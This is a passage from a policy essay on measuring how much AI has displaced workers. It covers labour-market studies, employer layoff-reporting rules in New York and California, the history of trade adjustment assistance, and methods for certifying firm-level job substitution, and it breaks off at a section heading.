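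The Danish evidence is the most direct because it includes data on who used AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations to official monthly records of pay and hours. It compares chatbot users with similar non-users, before and after the tools arrived. Two years after ChatGPT's release, the average effects on earnings and recorded hours were close to zero, and the data ruled out effects larger than 2 per cent.

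Employment also declined among young Danes in occupations exposed to AI. But the decline was no steeper at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others, even where the employer also supplied the tools and training. If employers had been replacing young workers with chatbots, the decline should have been concentrated at workplaces that adopted chatbots.

Three things weaken that inference. Even where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40 per cent of workers had used one at work, so the comparison group was partly treated. Employers also chose whether to adopt chatbots, and those that did may have been growing for other reasons. The records end in December 2024, before the more capable systems of the past two years. The result is still strong evidence that early chatbots did not cause the decline through the firms that adopted them, but weaker evidence about job losses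 at rivals that do not use AI.

### Interest rates, education and trends that began earlier

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and expensive borrowing discourages hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that occupations' sensitivity to interest rates did not explain the gap, partly because the most sensitive jobs, such as construction, have little exposure to AI. The gap has also kept widening since rates peaked. The team acknowledges that this check is limited because its measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the fall in young people's employment to monetary policy, which would leave at least 9 of the 12.4 points for everything else.

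The table shows how the payroll estimate changes when the researchers adjust for these and other differences between occupations. Each estimate is the change in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, from November 2022 to June 2026. The ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Adjusted for | Gap (percentage points) | Approximate 95% range |
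|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Education matters most, but it is unclear whether to adjust for it. If a high share of graduates mainly indicates book-learned work that AI can do, adjusting for it removes part of AI's effect, and 18 points is the better estimate. If something else has hurt young graduates, such as the disruption of schooling during the pandemic, 9 points is better. The team can't tell which is right from these data because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 per cent graduates. It has nothing to compare the most educated occupations with, like a forest evaluator with no similar forest outside the project.

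Education is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Among occupations where fewer than 30 per cent of workers are graduates, employment of young people still fell in those most exposed to AI and grew in those least exposed. But exposure made much less difference among occupations where more than 70 per cent of workers are graduates.

The pandemic is harder to rule out as an explanation. Exposed occupations, which people could often do from home, gained about 13 points on unexposed ones by mid-2020, lost that gain by November 2022, and have since lost about 17 points more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if the fall were only the end of a pandemic boom, it would have stopped at the old level. This is a fair reply, but exposed occupations were losing ground slightly faster before ChatGPT, when they lost 13 points in about 29 months, than after it, when they lost 17 points in 43 months.

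The result depends on the choice of baseline, as it did for forests. If the two groups are assumed to stay level from November 2022, all 17 points are due to something new. If the earlier trend is assumed to continue, none of the 17 points are left to attribute to AI. The second baseline is too strict, because a temporary boom explains the first part of the decline but not why it would continue. But the first is too generous if other long-running trends were already under way. Gan found that white-collar occupations that involve a lot of execution (first-draft work) had grown more slowly in every period studied since 2012, with no break after 2022.

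The timing of the fall in junior hiring raises another doubt about whether AI caused it. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming dates the start of the fall to about six months before ChatGPT's release. Tucker did find a sudden drop at the release, on top of some earlier shifts around the start of the pandemic. But few firms can have reorganised their work around a chatbot within months, so an immediate drop is also slightly hard to attribute to AI, although employers may have held back on hiring in anticipation.

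Remote work is another possible explanation, because it may make it harder to train new staff. When Lambert and Schindler, whose work Gan describes, included exposure to both AI and remote work in the same analysis of hiring, the AI effect shrank sharply and the remote-work effect remained. The payroll team followed the same method as closely as it could and still found that exposure to AI predicted a decline. The results may differ because the payroll team used payroll data, while Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements.

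A weak job market can also hurt young workers in exposed jobs, even without AI. Meng and Chen report similar relative declines in and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, long before generative AI. In a slow market, employers stop hiring before they lay anyone off, which most hurts people who do not yet have a job. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later, and a general hiring freeze would show up in this age group. However, the payroll data show a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that do not require a degree.

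The best evidence that AI reduced employment is a pattern that rival explanations do not obviously predict. Using Anthropic's data on how people use its Claude model, Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to the model from those where they mostly work alongside it. Where handing over was one standard deviation more common, employment of young workers grew about 10 points less. The association weakened steadily with age. Where working alongside the model was more common, employment of young workers did not decline significantly, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster. Employment in exposed jobs also fell most steeply in the states that used Claude most. But jobs that people can hand over to a machine differ in other ways from jobs they can't, and the states that use AI most may differ from others in how much they rely on the technology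 industry.

A different comparison can reverse the result. In Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung*, a researcher describes comparing each local industry with the same industry in other states, such as oil and gas in Texas and in Oklahoma, where the mix of jobs differs. The more exposed local industries had done better. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* reviews recent studies and concludes that claims of harm to particular groups are premature. That is slightly too cautious about the decline among the young, which both payroll and government records now show, but it is still premature to attribute that decline to AI.

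### How much a finding of no effect rules out

As with the Chinese wind farms, a statistically insignificant result does not prove there was no effect. The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks changes in the American job market since ChatGPT's release, and its comparison of occupations more and less exposed to AI shows no clear decline. Meng and Chen re-estimated this comparison using the government's monthly household survey and asked how much job loss it could have missed.

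The analysis started from surveys of how much people use AI. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, employed Americans aged 18 to 64 spent 4.1 to 6.3 per cent of their working hours using generative AI, and estimated that it saved them 1.4 to 2.2 per cent of their working time. In a 40-hour week, the higher figures come to about two and a half hours of use and 53 minutes saved. During the period covered by the Budget Lab comparison, each hour of AI use saved about 22 minutes.

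Meng and Chen call it full conversion when employers cut an hour of employment for every hour AI saves. Under full conversion, an occupation that did a tenth of its work with AI would employ about 3.6 per cent fewer people. The benchmark is the ratio of these two figures, 0.36.

From early 2022 to early 2026, employment in the exposed occupations rose by about 1.3 per cent relative to the less exposed ones, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 5.0 per cent to a rise of 7.6 per cent. Meng and Chen converted the 5.0 per cent fall into the same units as the benchmark by assuming that the hours an occupation spends on AI are proportional to its exposure score. The result is 0.39, which means the data are consistent with an occupation that does a tenth of its work with AI having lost up to 3.9 per cent of its jobs.

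The upper bound of 0.39 is above the benchmark of 0.36, so the null result does not exclude full conversion. In the original comparison, full conversion would have meant a relative fall of roughly 4.6 per cent, which is just inside the interval. The data are equally consistent with no job losses, or with gains. In a second comparison, based on a study by Chandar, the upper bound exceeded the benchmark by more, at 0.45 against 0.35.

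The margin in the first case is thin. When the pair removed the trend from 2015 to 2019, the bound fell to 0.38. An earlier version of that calculation, based on 499 random resamples of the data, appeared to exclude full conversion, but a version with almost two million did not. They also state that they chose several parts of the method after seeing the relevant results.

The assumption linking exposure to hours is the weakest part. The first comparison excludes full conversion only if AI hours rise with the exposure score at least 1.10 times as steeply as Meng and Chen assume. Across 22 broad groups of occupations, AI hours rose only about a quarter as steeply as they assume. The link may be closer across individual occupations, but if it is as weak as the broad groups suggest, the null result rules out even less.

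AI could cause larger losses than full conversion of the reported time savings would imply, because the surveys ask people who still have jobs about their own use. They miss the hours saved when software answers a customer without any employee taking part, and they miss people who were never hired. Full conversion is not especially likely, however. In Denmark, 85 per cent of chatbot users told Humlum and Vestergaard that they spent the time they saved on other tasks in the same job. That finding covers only people with jobs, and an employer whose staff get more done may still decide not to replace the next person who leaves.

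Even full conversion of saved time into job losses would eliminate only about one job in 45, at the highest estimate of time saved. A household survey can't reliably detect a loss that small within a few occupations. Meng and Chen suggest that trackers publish AI hours by occupation alongside their employment comparisons, which would replace the weakest assumption with a measurement. In their separate analysis of official estimates for 686 occupations, the margin of error would have to shrink by 51 to 64 per cent before the same estimate could exclude full conversion.

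### What AI companies' usage logs record

AI companies' records show far more than any survey does about what people ask their systems to do. The Anthropic report uses these records to build a score called observed exposure. A task counts if a language model could do it and the records show enough people using Claude for it at work. Tasks that people hand over completely receive full weight, and tasks they do together with the model receive half. The researchers then average the tasks, weighting each by its share of working time.

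Computer programmers scored highest, with 75 per cent of their work covered, and data entry clerks scored 67 per cent. Computing and mathematical jobs as a whole scored 33 per cent, although a language model could in theory speed up 94 per cent of the work. Observed exposure is therefore a better guide to current use than a list of what AI could do. Authorising drug refills, for example, is rated fully exposed in theory, but the researchers never saw Claude do it.

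A log entry records a request and an answer, but not what the user would have done without the AI. Suppose a shopkeeper who could never afford a lawyer asks for a draft lease, and a law firm that has just let a paralegal go asks for the same lease. The two entries may look identical, but only the second involves substitution. A third user might be a paralegal who hands over the draft, keeps the job and spends the afternoon on something else. Anthropic's label for tasks that users hand over describes the conversation, not the effect on employment.

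Logs also cover only the company's own customers, so an occupation may score zero because its workers use a competitor's product. Nearly a third of workers in the Anthropic analysis had zero coverage because their tasks appeared too rarely in the data. Many of them, such as cooks and lifeguards, probably use little AI, but researchers can't distinguish them from another company's customers using the logs alone. Humlum and Vestergaard note that their surveys, unlike AI companies' usage data, cover every chatbot product, include people who use none, and link to official employment records.

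Online freelance markets come closer to recording substitution because each advertisement is a task that somebody was willing to pay a person for. Studies reviewed by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that demand fell by 20 to 50 per cent for skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation. But the researchers still had to estimate how many advertisements clients would have posted without AI. AI usage logs can improve the exposure score, and they helped to show that the decline among young workers is concentrated where people hand tasks over to AI, but they cannot replace the comparison group.

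### Why a national gap cannot become a bill for one employer

The current evidence is good enough to say that young workers in exposed occupations have fallen behind, that reduced hiring is the main reason, and that AI has probably contributed. AI's share of the gap is uncertain, but it is probably less than the whole 19 per cent. A government could reasonably use these population estimates to decide where to offer training or hiring subsidies, or to watch for a larger effect. They give weaker support for a precise legal threshold, because a single adjustment for education can halve the estimate for the same workers.

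The estimate also leaves out anything that affects all occupations equally. If AI lowered employment by 2 per cent in every group, the gap between the groups would stay the same. Massenkoff and McCrory point out that their method would not attribute a parallel rise in unemployment to AI.

Dividing the gap among employers creates a different problem, because a firm's share would not depend on whether it had used AI to replace workers. Suppose a tax authority attributed the whole 19 per cent to AI and divided it among firms according to the number of young people each employs in exposed jobs. A firm with 50 such workers would owe tax on about 12 missing young workers, whether it had replaced its trainees with AI software, had never bought any, or had used AI to win new customers and hire more staff. A firm that had stopped hiring young people altogether would have no such workers and would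 owe nothing.

Looking at which firms use AI doesn't solve this. In Denmark, workplaces that promoted chatbots showed no extra decline in employment, so a charge based on adoption would not have matched any measured job loss. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not test this in their data because ADP had anonymised the firms. They did find that employment of young workers grew in about 30 per cent of the most exposed occupations, so even charging each occupation at the average rate would affect many where no job losses were visible. An average across other firms does not show what one firm would have done without AI.

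## Asking employers whether AI caused a layoff

Several governments have decided to ask employers whether AI caused a layoff, because an employer knows more than any statistician about why it cut a particular job. To give this kind of answer, called a self-report, the employer has to judge whether the layoff would have happened without AI. This means setting its own counterfactual baseline, usually without writing it down.

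Even an honest employer may not know whether AI caused a layoff. Suppose a finance director orders every department to cut its budget by 10 per cent. The support manager dismisses 20 people and buys an AI system so that the remaining staff can cope. The director would blame costs, and the manager might say that the layoffs were possible only because of the AI. Without it, the company might have dismissed 12 people in support and 8 somewhere else, but nobody had any reason to work that out.

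### Sole, main, substantial and partial causes

Most layoffs have more than one cause, so a law requiring employers to report layoffs caused by AI has to specify how large a part AI must have played. Suppose four employers each lay off 100 people, but each would have laid off a different number without AI, for example because sales were falling.

| Laid off even without AI | Laid off because of AI | AI the sole cause? | Main cause? | Substantial cause? | Partial cause? |
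|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 30 | 70 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 60 | 40 | No | No | Probably | Yes |
| 95 | 5 | No | No | Probably not | Yes |

AI caused 215 job losses. An agency that counted every job in each qualifying layoff would report 100 under the sole-cause test, 200 under main cause, 300 under substantial cause and 400 under partial cause. It would do better to ask each employer how many of the job losses AI caused. But if the 100 people in the third row all did the same work, there may be no fact about which 40 lost their jobs to AI.

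The shares need not add up to the total either. Suppose a company will close an office of 100 people only if the office starts to lose money. The office loses some work to a new AI system and more from losing a contract. Either loss alone would have left it in profit, but the two together make it unprofitable, and it closes. Avoiding either loss would have saved all 100 jobs, so each cause accounts for all 100 and the shares add up to 200.

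Conversely, the but-for rule can find no cause. If a company drops a product in the same month that its AI becomes able to answer every question about it, either change alone would have eliminated the support jobs. Removing only one would not have saved them, so neither counts as a cause under the rule. American courts often handle such cases by asking whether each cause was a substantial factor in the result.

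The word "AI" is ambiguous too. Lee's *AI Layoffs Tracker* counts layoffs in technology companies that the company or the press attributed to AI. These include cuts that replace people with AI, cuts that free money for AI investment, and cuts in response to market disruption from AI. If a company dismisses 1,000 salespeople to pay for AI data centres, AI caused the layoffs in the sense that they would not have happened without it, but no software has taken over the salespeople's work.

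### New York's checkbox

The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act and similar state laws require American employers to give advance warning of large layoffs. The federal law applies to employers with at least 100 staff who lay off 50 or more at one site, while New York's thresholds are 50 staff and 25 layoffs, according to the Society for Human Resource Management's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* (2025).

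In March 2025 New York added a question to its layoff notice form, which employers file at least 90 days before the cuts. According to Entrepreneur, employers must indicate whether "technological innovation or automation" is a reason for the cuts. Those who tick the box then select the technology, such as AI or robots, from a menu.

By the end of January 2026, the state had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers. According to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*, none of the employers gave AI as the reason. The National Law Review reports that none cited any other automation either, and that the form asks only whether technology contributed to the layoffs. Under this partial-cause test, all four employers in the table should have ticked the box.

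If the 162 employers were typical and answered accurately, the true share of such employers with any layoffs due to technology would probably be below 2 per cent, which is possible but hard to believe. Employers also have an obvious reason not to tick the box. Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025) quotes the firm's chief executive, Sarah Rodehorst, who sees "real reputational risk" in blaming a layoff on AI. A surcharge proposed in New York could add a financial cost.

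Leaving the box empty is much safer. An empty box can mean "no", "we are not sure" or "nobody read the question", so it is hard to prove false. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, thinks "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" until there is clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory.

### What employers announce in public

Employers are much more willing to mention AI in their own announcements. The Challenger tally of 142,393 cuts attributed to AI relies on the reasons employers give. Nobody checks those reasons, and employers may choose them to please investors.

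The monthly figures swing too much to reflect the spread of a technology. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) lists AI as the stated reason for 38,579 cuts in May, the highest monthly total on record and 40 per cent of all cuts that month. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) gives 1,265 for October (3 per cent) and 20,992 for November (28 per cent), a roughly 17-fold rise in one month.

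A few large employers can produce such a jump. Consumer goods companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, the industry's highest monthly total since at least 2012, according to the *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026). One of those companies, Procter & Gamble, said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030 and named AI among the reasons. The plan is a forecast, and the company would have to guess how large its workforce would have been in 2030 without AI. CME Group (2026), a financial exchange operator, warns in its guide to the data that the tally does not separate cuts planned for the near future from later ones.

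The tally also seems to assign each cut only one reason, since the published counts for each reason add up without overlap. If a company says AI was one of several factors, all its cuts must be counted under either AI or another reason. For the four employers in the table, the count could be as high as 400.

The tally is therefore a poor measure, but it conflicts less with New York's zero than it appears to, because the two cover different periods. New York's notices date from March 2025 to January 2026, before most of the surge in public claims. In the first eleven months of 2025, the Challenger tally attributed 54,694 of 1,170,821 cuts to AI, or under 5 per cent. At that rate, about 1,300 of New York's 28,300 workers would have lost their jobs to AI, rather than the roughly 5,900 implied by the 2026 rate of 21 per cent. A few employers could account for 1,300 jobs, and those employers might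 all have been in other states. New York's zero is probably too low, but we can't tell by how much from the national tally.

Some critics think public claims overstate how many layoffs AI has caused, a practice they call "AI washing". Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) quotes Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data firm Lightcast, who says the labour data do not show AI replacing workers on a large scale. The article adds that if an employer cannot name the work its plan will redesign, the plan looks much like ordinary cost cutting.

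The criticism is plausible, but the labour data support it only weakly. American employers lay off well over a million people in a typical month, so even if all 142,393 claims were true, they would barely show up in national statistics.

The change in the totals is slightly better evidence. Cuts attributed to AI rose 160 per cent between the first eleven months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, while all announced cuts fell 41 per cent. That could mean employers are blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway. But cuts for other reasons fell, particularly the large federal government cuts of 2025, so AI's share would have risen even if every employer had told the truth.

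New York's zero and the Challenger tally both count layoffs, so they miss the drop in hiring behind most of the decline in employment among young workers. An employer that stops hiring doesn't have to file a layoff notice or announce a cut. The two figures therefore aren't lower and upper limits on the jobs lost to AI.

### How California's wording changed

With SB 951, which began as an ambitious bill, California came close to requiring employers to report when they stopped hiring because of AI. In July 2026, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in *SB 951* (2026) that the bill was needed because lawmakers had no reliable data on when, where and how AI contributed to layoffs and hiring freezes. Governor Gavin Newsom had also ordered a review of the state's layoff-notice law in May, according to Burns's *Is California reimagining WARN for the AI era?*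 (2026).

CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) reproduces the bill's successive versions, and LegiScan's *CA SB951* (2026) dates the amendments. As introduced in February, the bill would have required employers to give 90 days' notice of any technological displacement affecting 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce. Employers who failed to give notice would have owed back pay. All employers covered by the bill would also have had to notify the state if they reduced or stopped hiring "due to" AI or other automation.

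In March, legislators narrowed the hiring rule to changes "directly and primarily due to" the technology. By May, it covered only a complete stop in hiring "caused in whole" by the technology. Few employers would have had to report under that wording, because almost any could point to another cause, such as a slow quarter.

In July legislators dropped the separate scheme and instead added questions to the state's existing layoff notice, for cuts caused "in whole or in substantial part" by AI or other automated technology. The rule on hiring remained until 21 August, when they replaced it with a report that the state's Employment Development Department must write by January 2028. For that report, a stop in hiring counts if AI caused it "in whole or in part". This test, which creates work only for a government department, is looser than the one used when employers would have had to report on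 themselves.

Newsom signed SB 951 on 30 September. The special notice must state at the top that it concerns a technology displacement. It must also give the number, occupation and location of the layoffs substantially due to automation, the job functions the technology will take over, and the type of system. Because the technology must be replacing or automating positions, cuts made to pay for data centres don't count.

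Asking employers for a number is an improvement on New York's checkbox. If the four employers in the table answered honestly, three would report 100, 70 and 40 layoffs, and the fourth would file an ordinary notice. The total would be 210, close to the true 215.

However, the law applies only to sites that employ at least 75 people, and only if they close, move, or lay off 50 or more people within 30 days. According to the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026), the April version of the bill also covered independent contractors who had worked for at least six months. The signed version covers employees. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) notes that the penalties are unchanged. The civil penalty is at most $500 a day, or $30,000 for 60 days, and it is unclear whether it applies to a notice that arrives on time but omits AI.

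The start date is also uncertain. Giella gives July 2027, but the signed text contains no start date, and a California law without one ordinarily takes effect the following January. Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026) gives 1 July 2027 as the start date of a different law, on automated dismissals, which Newsom signed the same day. The layoff notices therefore seem more likely to start in January 2027.

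### Other American rules

Connecticut's law and a bill in Congress again use different wording. Connecticut's Public Act 26-15, in force since October 2026, requires layoff notices to address whether the cuts are connected to AI or other technological change, according to Giella. The federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would have the Department of Labor publish employers' reports. A bipartisan House version was introduced in June 2026.

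| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Required link between AI and the layoff |
|---|---|---|
| New York layoff form | In use since March 2025 | Technology contributed to it |
| New York S8706 | Senate bill | AI caused it "in full or in part" |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | In force | It is connected to AI or other technological change |
| California SB 951 | Signed | Automation caused it "in whole or in substantial part" |
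| Federal Clarity Act | Before both houses of Congress | It was substantially due to AI |

Giella's account of state rules in December 2026 does not mention S8706, so it had probably not become law by then. The bill's partial-cause test would at least match the existing New York form.

These states' figures shouldn't be added together because the states have different reporting rules. In the table's fourth case, where AI accounts for 5 layoffs in 100, the employer should report in New York and probably in Connecticut, but not in California. If New York and California both published accurate totals, New York's would be higher even if AI had caused the same number of layoffs in each.

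### Sixty years of deciding whether imports caused a layoff

Government officials, as well as employers, can assign a cause to a layoff. From 1962 to 2022, the American programme Trade Adjustment Assistance offered retraining and income support to workers who had lost their jobs to foreign competition, so officials had to decide which layoffs imports had caused.

Under the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, workers had to prove that tariff cuts were the major cause of a rise in imports and that those imports were the major factor in their job losses. If a shoe factory laid off 100 people, 40 because of imports and 60 because of a recession, their claim would fail. If imports accounted for 70 of the layoffs, the claim could still fail, because imports might have risen mainly due to low foreign wages rather than tariff cuts. The Tariff Commission, which judged the claims, approved none until November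 1969.

In the Trade Act of 1974, Congress loosened the test, dropped the link to tariff cuts, and gave the decisions to the Department of Labor. Imports now only needed to have "contributed importantly" to the layoffs, which the act defined as being a cause "which is important but not necessarily more important than any other cause". The shoe workers in the first case would probably have qualified. In 1980 about half a million workers received payments, many of them in the car industry.

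That same year the car workers' union and Ford asked for protection from imported cars under another part of the 1974 act, which required imports to be at least as important as any other cause of the industry's harm. In November 1980 the International Trade Commission turned them down by three votes to two, because the majority thought the recession had done more harm. Imports had therefore contributed enough to car workers' layoffs to qualify them for retraining, but not enough to the industry's harm to qualify it for protection. The two decisions were consistent because they applied different tests.

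A claim for assistance began with a petition from a group of workers, their union or their employer. An investigator then collected the firm's sales, production and employment figures, and often asked its customers whether they had bought less from the firm and more from abroad. The customers' answers had a great advantage over a checkbox because they came from outside the firm, but they could show only that the firm had lost orders to imports. The investigator still had to judge whether the jobs would have survived without that loss.

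Some investigators approved more petitions than others, although the department assigned cases almost at random. Similar groups of workers therefore got different answers depending on who read their file. Benjamin Hyman's 2018 study, *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, used these differences to estimate that workers who won approval earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years.

The investigators were public officials who applied the same test and had nothing to gain from either answer. Their disagreements suggest that any finding that AI caused a particular layoff would still depend heavily on judgement, even without a conflict of interest. Strict and lenient decisions may balance out over thousands of cases, but this doesn't help workers whose petition went to a strict investigator.

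AI is a harder case than imports. Customs officers count goods at the border, but a company's use of AI takes place inside the company. Customers who switch to a foreign supplier can say so, but few outsiders know why an insurer needs fewer claims handlers. The employer's position also differs, because a firm that blames AI is describing its own decision, whereas a firm that blamed imports was describing something its competitors had done to it and might even sign the petition itself.

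### Whether flawed reports are still worth collecting

A biased count can show trends only if the bias stays constant, and the evidence suggests that it does not. If employers always admitted to half of their AI layoffs, a doubling in the reports would mean a doubling in the layoffs. But Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm behind the tally, said of November's jump that the difference was "who is citing it", since consumer goods makers and insurers had joined the technology companies. The rise may reflect more use of AI in those industries, more willingness to mention it, or both. New York's count has always been zero, so it has no trend to show.

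Another argument is that reporting might deter employers from replacing people. New York's reports don't show whether any employer held back, but employers there still gave notice to 28,300 workers without ticking the box. Employers seem to find the admission more embarrassing than the layoff. Deterrence also makes measurement harder, since fewer employers will admit to replacing people if the admission does them more harm.

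The best argument for asking employers is that a notice creates a record. If a company tells investors that AI will take over claims handling, and in the same month files a notice of claims handler layoffs without mentioning AI, a labour department or a union can compare the two statements. California's questions about job functions and the type of system make such checks easier, because investigators can compare the answers with software contracts and job advertisements.

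California's design is weak because only employers who concede that AI caused a layoff have to give these details. An employer who denies it files the ordinary notice, which contains nothing specific to check. Legislators could easily fix this by requiring every employer who files a layoff notice to answer yes or no, state the main reasons for the layoff, and list any automated system introduced in the affected jobs over the past year. Others could then disprove a false "no".

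The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 951 because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The cost objection is weak because the law applies only to employers who must already write a notice. The penalty objection is stronger because the law does not define "substantial", and a careful employer in the table's third row could honestly answer either way.

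On balance, the reports are worth having because they cost little and give investigators somewhere to start. Governments should publish them as counts of what employers admitted. New York's count of zero, for instance, should not appear in official statistics as the number of jobs lost to AI.

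## Whether a firm's AI substitution could be certified

When an employer says how many jobs AI replaced, nobody outside the firm has checked the baseline. To tax a firm on its displaced hours, an authority would need a figure that an outsider had calculated and could defend, as an offset certifier is supposed to do for tonnes of carbon dioxide. There are at least five ways to produce such a figure, and recent experiments and company records give some idea of how each would perform.

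### Conditions for a credible baseline

The failures of offset programmes suggest five conditions for certification. First, someone with no stake in the answer should set the baseline, using a method chosen before anybody knows the outcome. The number can be calculated later, since the best forest estimates used what had happened in similar forest. Second, the data should be hard for the firm to alter, unlike the output of waste gas at the refrigerant factories. Third, firms should be required to join, because those with errors in their favour are the most likely to volunteer. Fourth, the error should be small compared with the sum at stake. Fifth, the count should include work that has moved to contractors or other firms.

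A tax could meet two of these conditions by law, if it applied to every firm and a public agency did the calculation. Whether it met the other three would depend on the method. Ayers and colleagues compare forest protocols by the assumptions a buyer must accept for the credits to be accurate. Methods for measuring AI substitution can be compared in the same way, because each gives the right answer under some assumption.

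### Last year's headcount

The simplest method is to subtract a firm's paid hours this year from last year's, using its payroll tax returns, and attribute any fall to AI if the firm uses it. Tax authorities already have most of the data, and a firm can't easily falsify its returns because they have to match its workers' own tax records. But the result is right only if the firm would have paid for the same number of hours in both years without AI.

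Few firms stay the same size for long. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, shrinking American workplaces lost 5.8 million jobs in the first quarter of 2026 and closing ones lost another 1.5 million. The total is about fifty times the number of job cuts that employers publicly attributed to AI in the first eleven months of the year. *Firm Growth and Stagnation in the United States*, a study of Census Bureau records, shows that firms' growth rates varied widely before generative AI was in general use. In a typical year of the 2010s, about a tenth of workers were at firms that shrank by 18 per cent or more, and another tenth were at firms that grew by 26 per cent or more.

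The method is also biased after a boom. Firms that grew last year are much more likely to shrink this year, because some of the growth was temporary. If a retailer hired 500 people for one exceptional year, bought a chatbot, and then let them go, it would appear to have replaced them with AI.

### A sector benchmark of hours per unit

An agency could instead work out the average hours that firms in a sector need per unit of output, such as one insurance claim. It would multiply that average by each firm's output and subtract the firm's actual hours. This method requires a common unit of output, which exists for claims and phone calls but hardly for legal advice. It also assumes that every firm would have needed the average number of hours without AI.

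According to IZA World of Labor's *The importance of measuring dispersion in firm-level outcomes*, labour productivity commonly differs by about 3 to 1 between firms in the same industry. Suppose the benchmark is one hour per claim and two insurers each settle 100,000 claims. One has always needed only 50,000 hours, without any AI, so the method counts 50,000 displaced hours. AI cut the other's hours from 150,000 to 100,000, which equals the benchmark, so the method counts none. Californian forests that already held more carbon than the regional average earned credits through the same error.

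The agency could avoid this by starting from each firm's own earlier hours per claim and adjusting them by the average change in the sector. But as AI spreads, the sector average falls too, and a firm that has displaced as much work as the average firm would appear to have displaced none. If the agency froze the benchmark at its 2022 level, it would attribute every later improvement to AI.

Revenue is a risky unit for measuring substitution, even though every firm has it, because it can grow while demand for labour stays the same. Kim, Kim and Koning's *Mapping AI into Production* (2026) reports an experiment on 515 fast-growing start-ups, some of which were randomly chosen to receive information about how other firms had reorganised around AI. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, the other start-ups had the same AI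 tools and technical training but attended general entrepreneurship workshops instead. The informed start-ups found 44 per cent more uses for AI and earned 1.9 times as much revenue, while their demand for labour did not change.

If the control group had set the benchmark, an informed start-up with average staff and 1.9 times the revenue would appear to have displaced 47 per cent of its baseline hours, even though the experiment found that the extra AI use displaced none. Both groups had AI, so the experiment did not measure the effect of having it.

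### Matched control firms

The independent forest evaluators' method could also be adapted to firms. For each firm that adopts AI, an assessor finds non-adopters with a similar size, industry, mix of jobs and past growth to serve as controls. The assessor then calculates the baseline by applying the controls' average headcount growth since the adoption date to the adopter's headcount on that date. This requires payroll data for all the firms and a reliable record of which use AI and since when. The method assumes that adopters differ from their controls only in using AI.

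Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, had unusually good data to test this. They studied the use of GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, at 5,414 multinational firms that employ 38 per cent of American programmers. (Microsoft owns GitHub and employs one of the authors.) GitHub's licence records show when each firm bought the tool. Monthly hiring also fell at firms that never bought it, from 2.7 per cent of staff to 1.8 per cent between January 2022 and December 2024. An assessor without a control group would have attributed a similar fall among the adopters to AI.

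A simple comparison of adopters and non-adopters produced contradictory results. Relative to non-adopters, adopters' technical hiring fell by 10.1 per cent after the release of ChatGPT, while their technical headcount was 6.7 per cent higher. Adopters had hired much more heavily in the boom of 2021, so their hiring had further to fall and their workforce was already larger. Matching firms on past hiring would remove some of this difference, but it can't remove differences in unrecorded plans.

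Raymond and Dillon addressed this problem by comparing firms whose contract reviews happened to fall at different times. All the firms already stored code on GitHub, and each already had a date for its next contract review when Copilot launched in January 2023. A review brings together the lawyers, security staff and buyers who must approve new software, so a firm with an early review could buy Copilot more easily. A year after their reviews, firms were about 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs, and their monthly technical hiring was 7.6 per cent lower.

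If Copilot explains the whole difference, it cut quarterly technical hiring by 29 per cent, from about 55 people to 39, at the firms that adopted it because of their review. Departures and total technical headcount did not change. Copilot plausibly does explain the whole difference, because reviews before it existed did not affect technical hiring, and later reviews did not affect hiring of staff such as accountants. Raymond and Dillon also checked for one kind of shifted work, and found no sign that the firms had moved hiring to India.

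This is probably the best evidence so far that an AI tool reduces hiring, but nobody could use it to bill an individual firm. The 29 per cent is an average for firms that bought Copilot because their review came up and would not otherwise have bought it yet. Nobody can tell which firms these are, because some firms that adopted after an early review would have bought it anyway. There are also fewer firms left to serve as controls, since 62 per cent of the sample had adopted Copilot by mid-2025.

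### The arithmetic of noise

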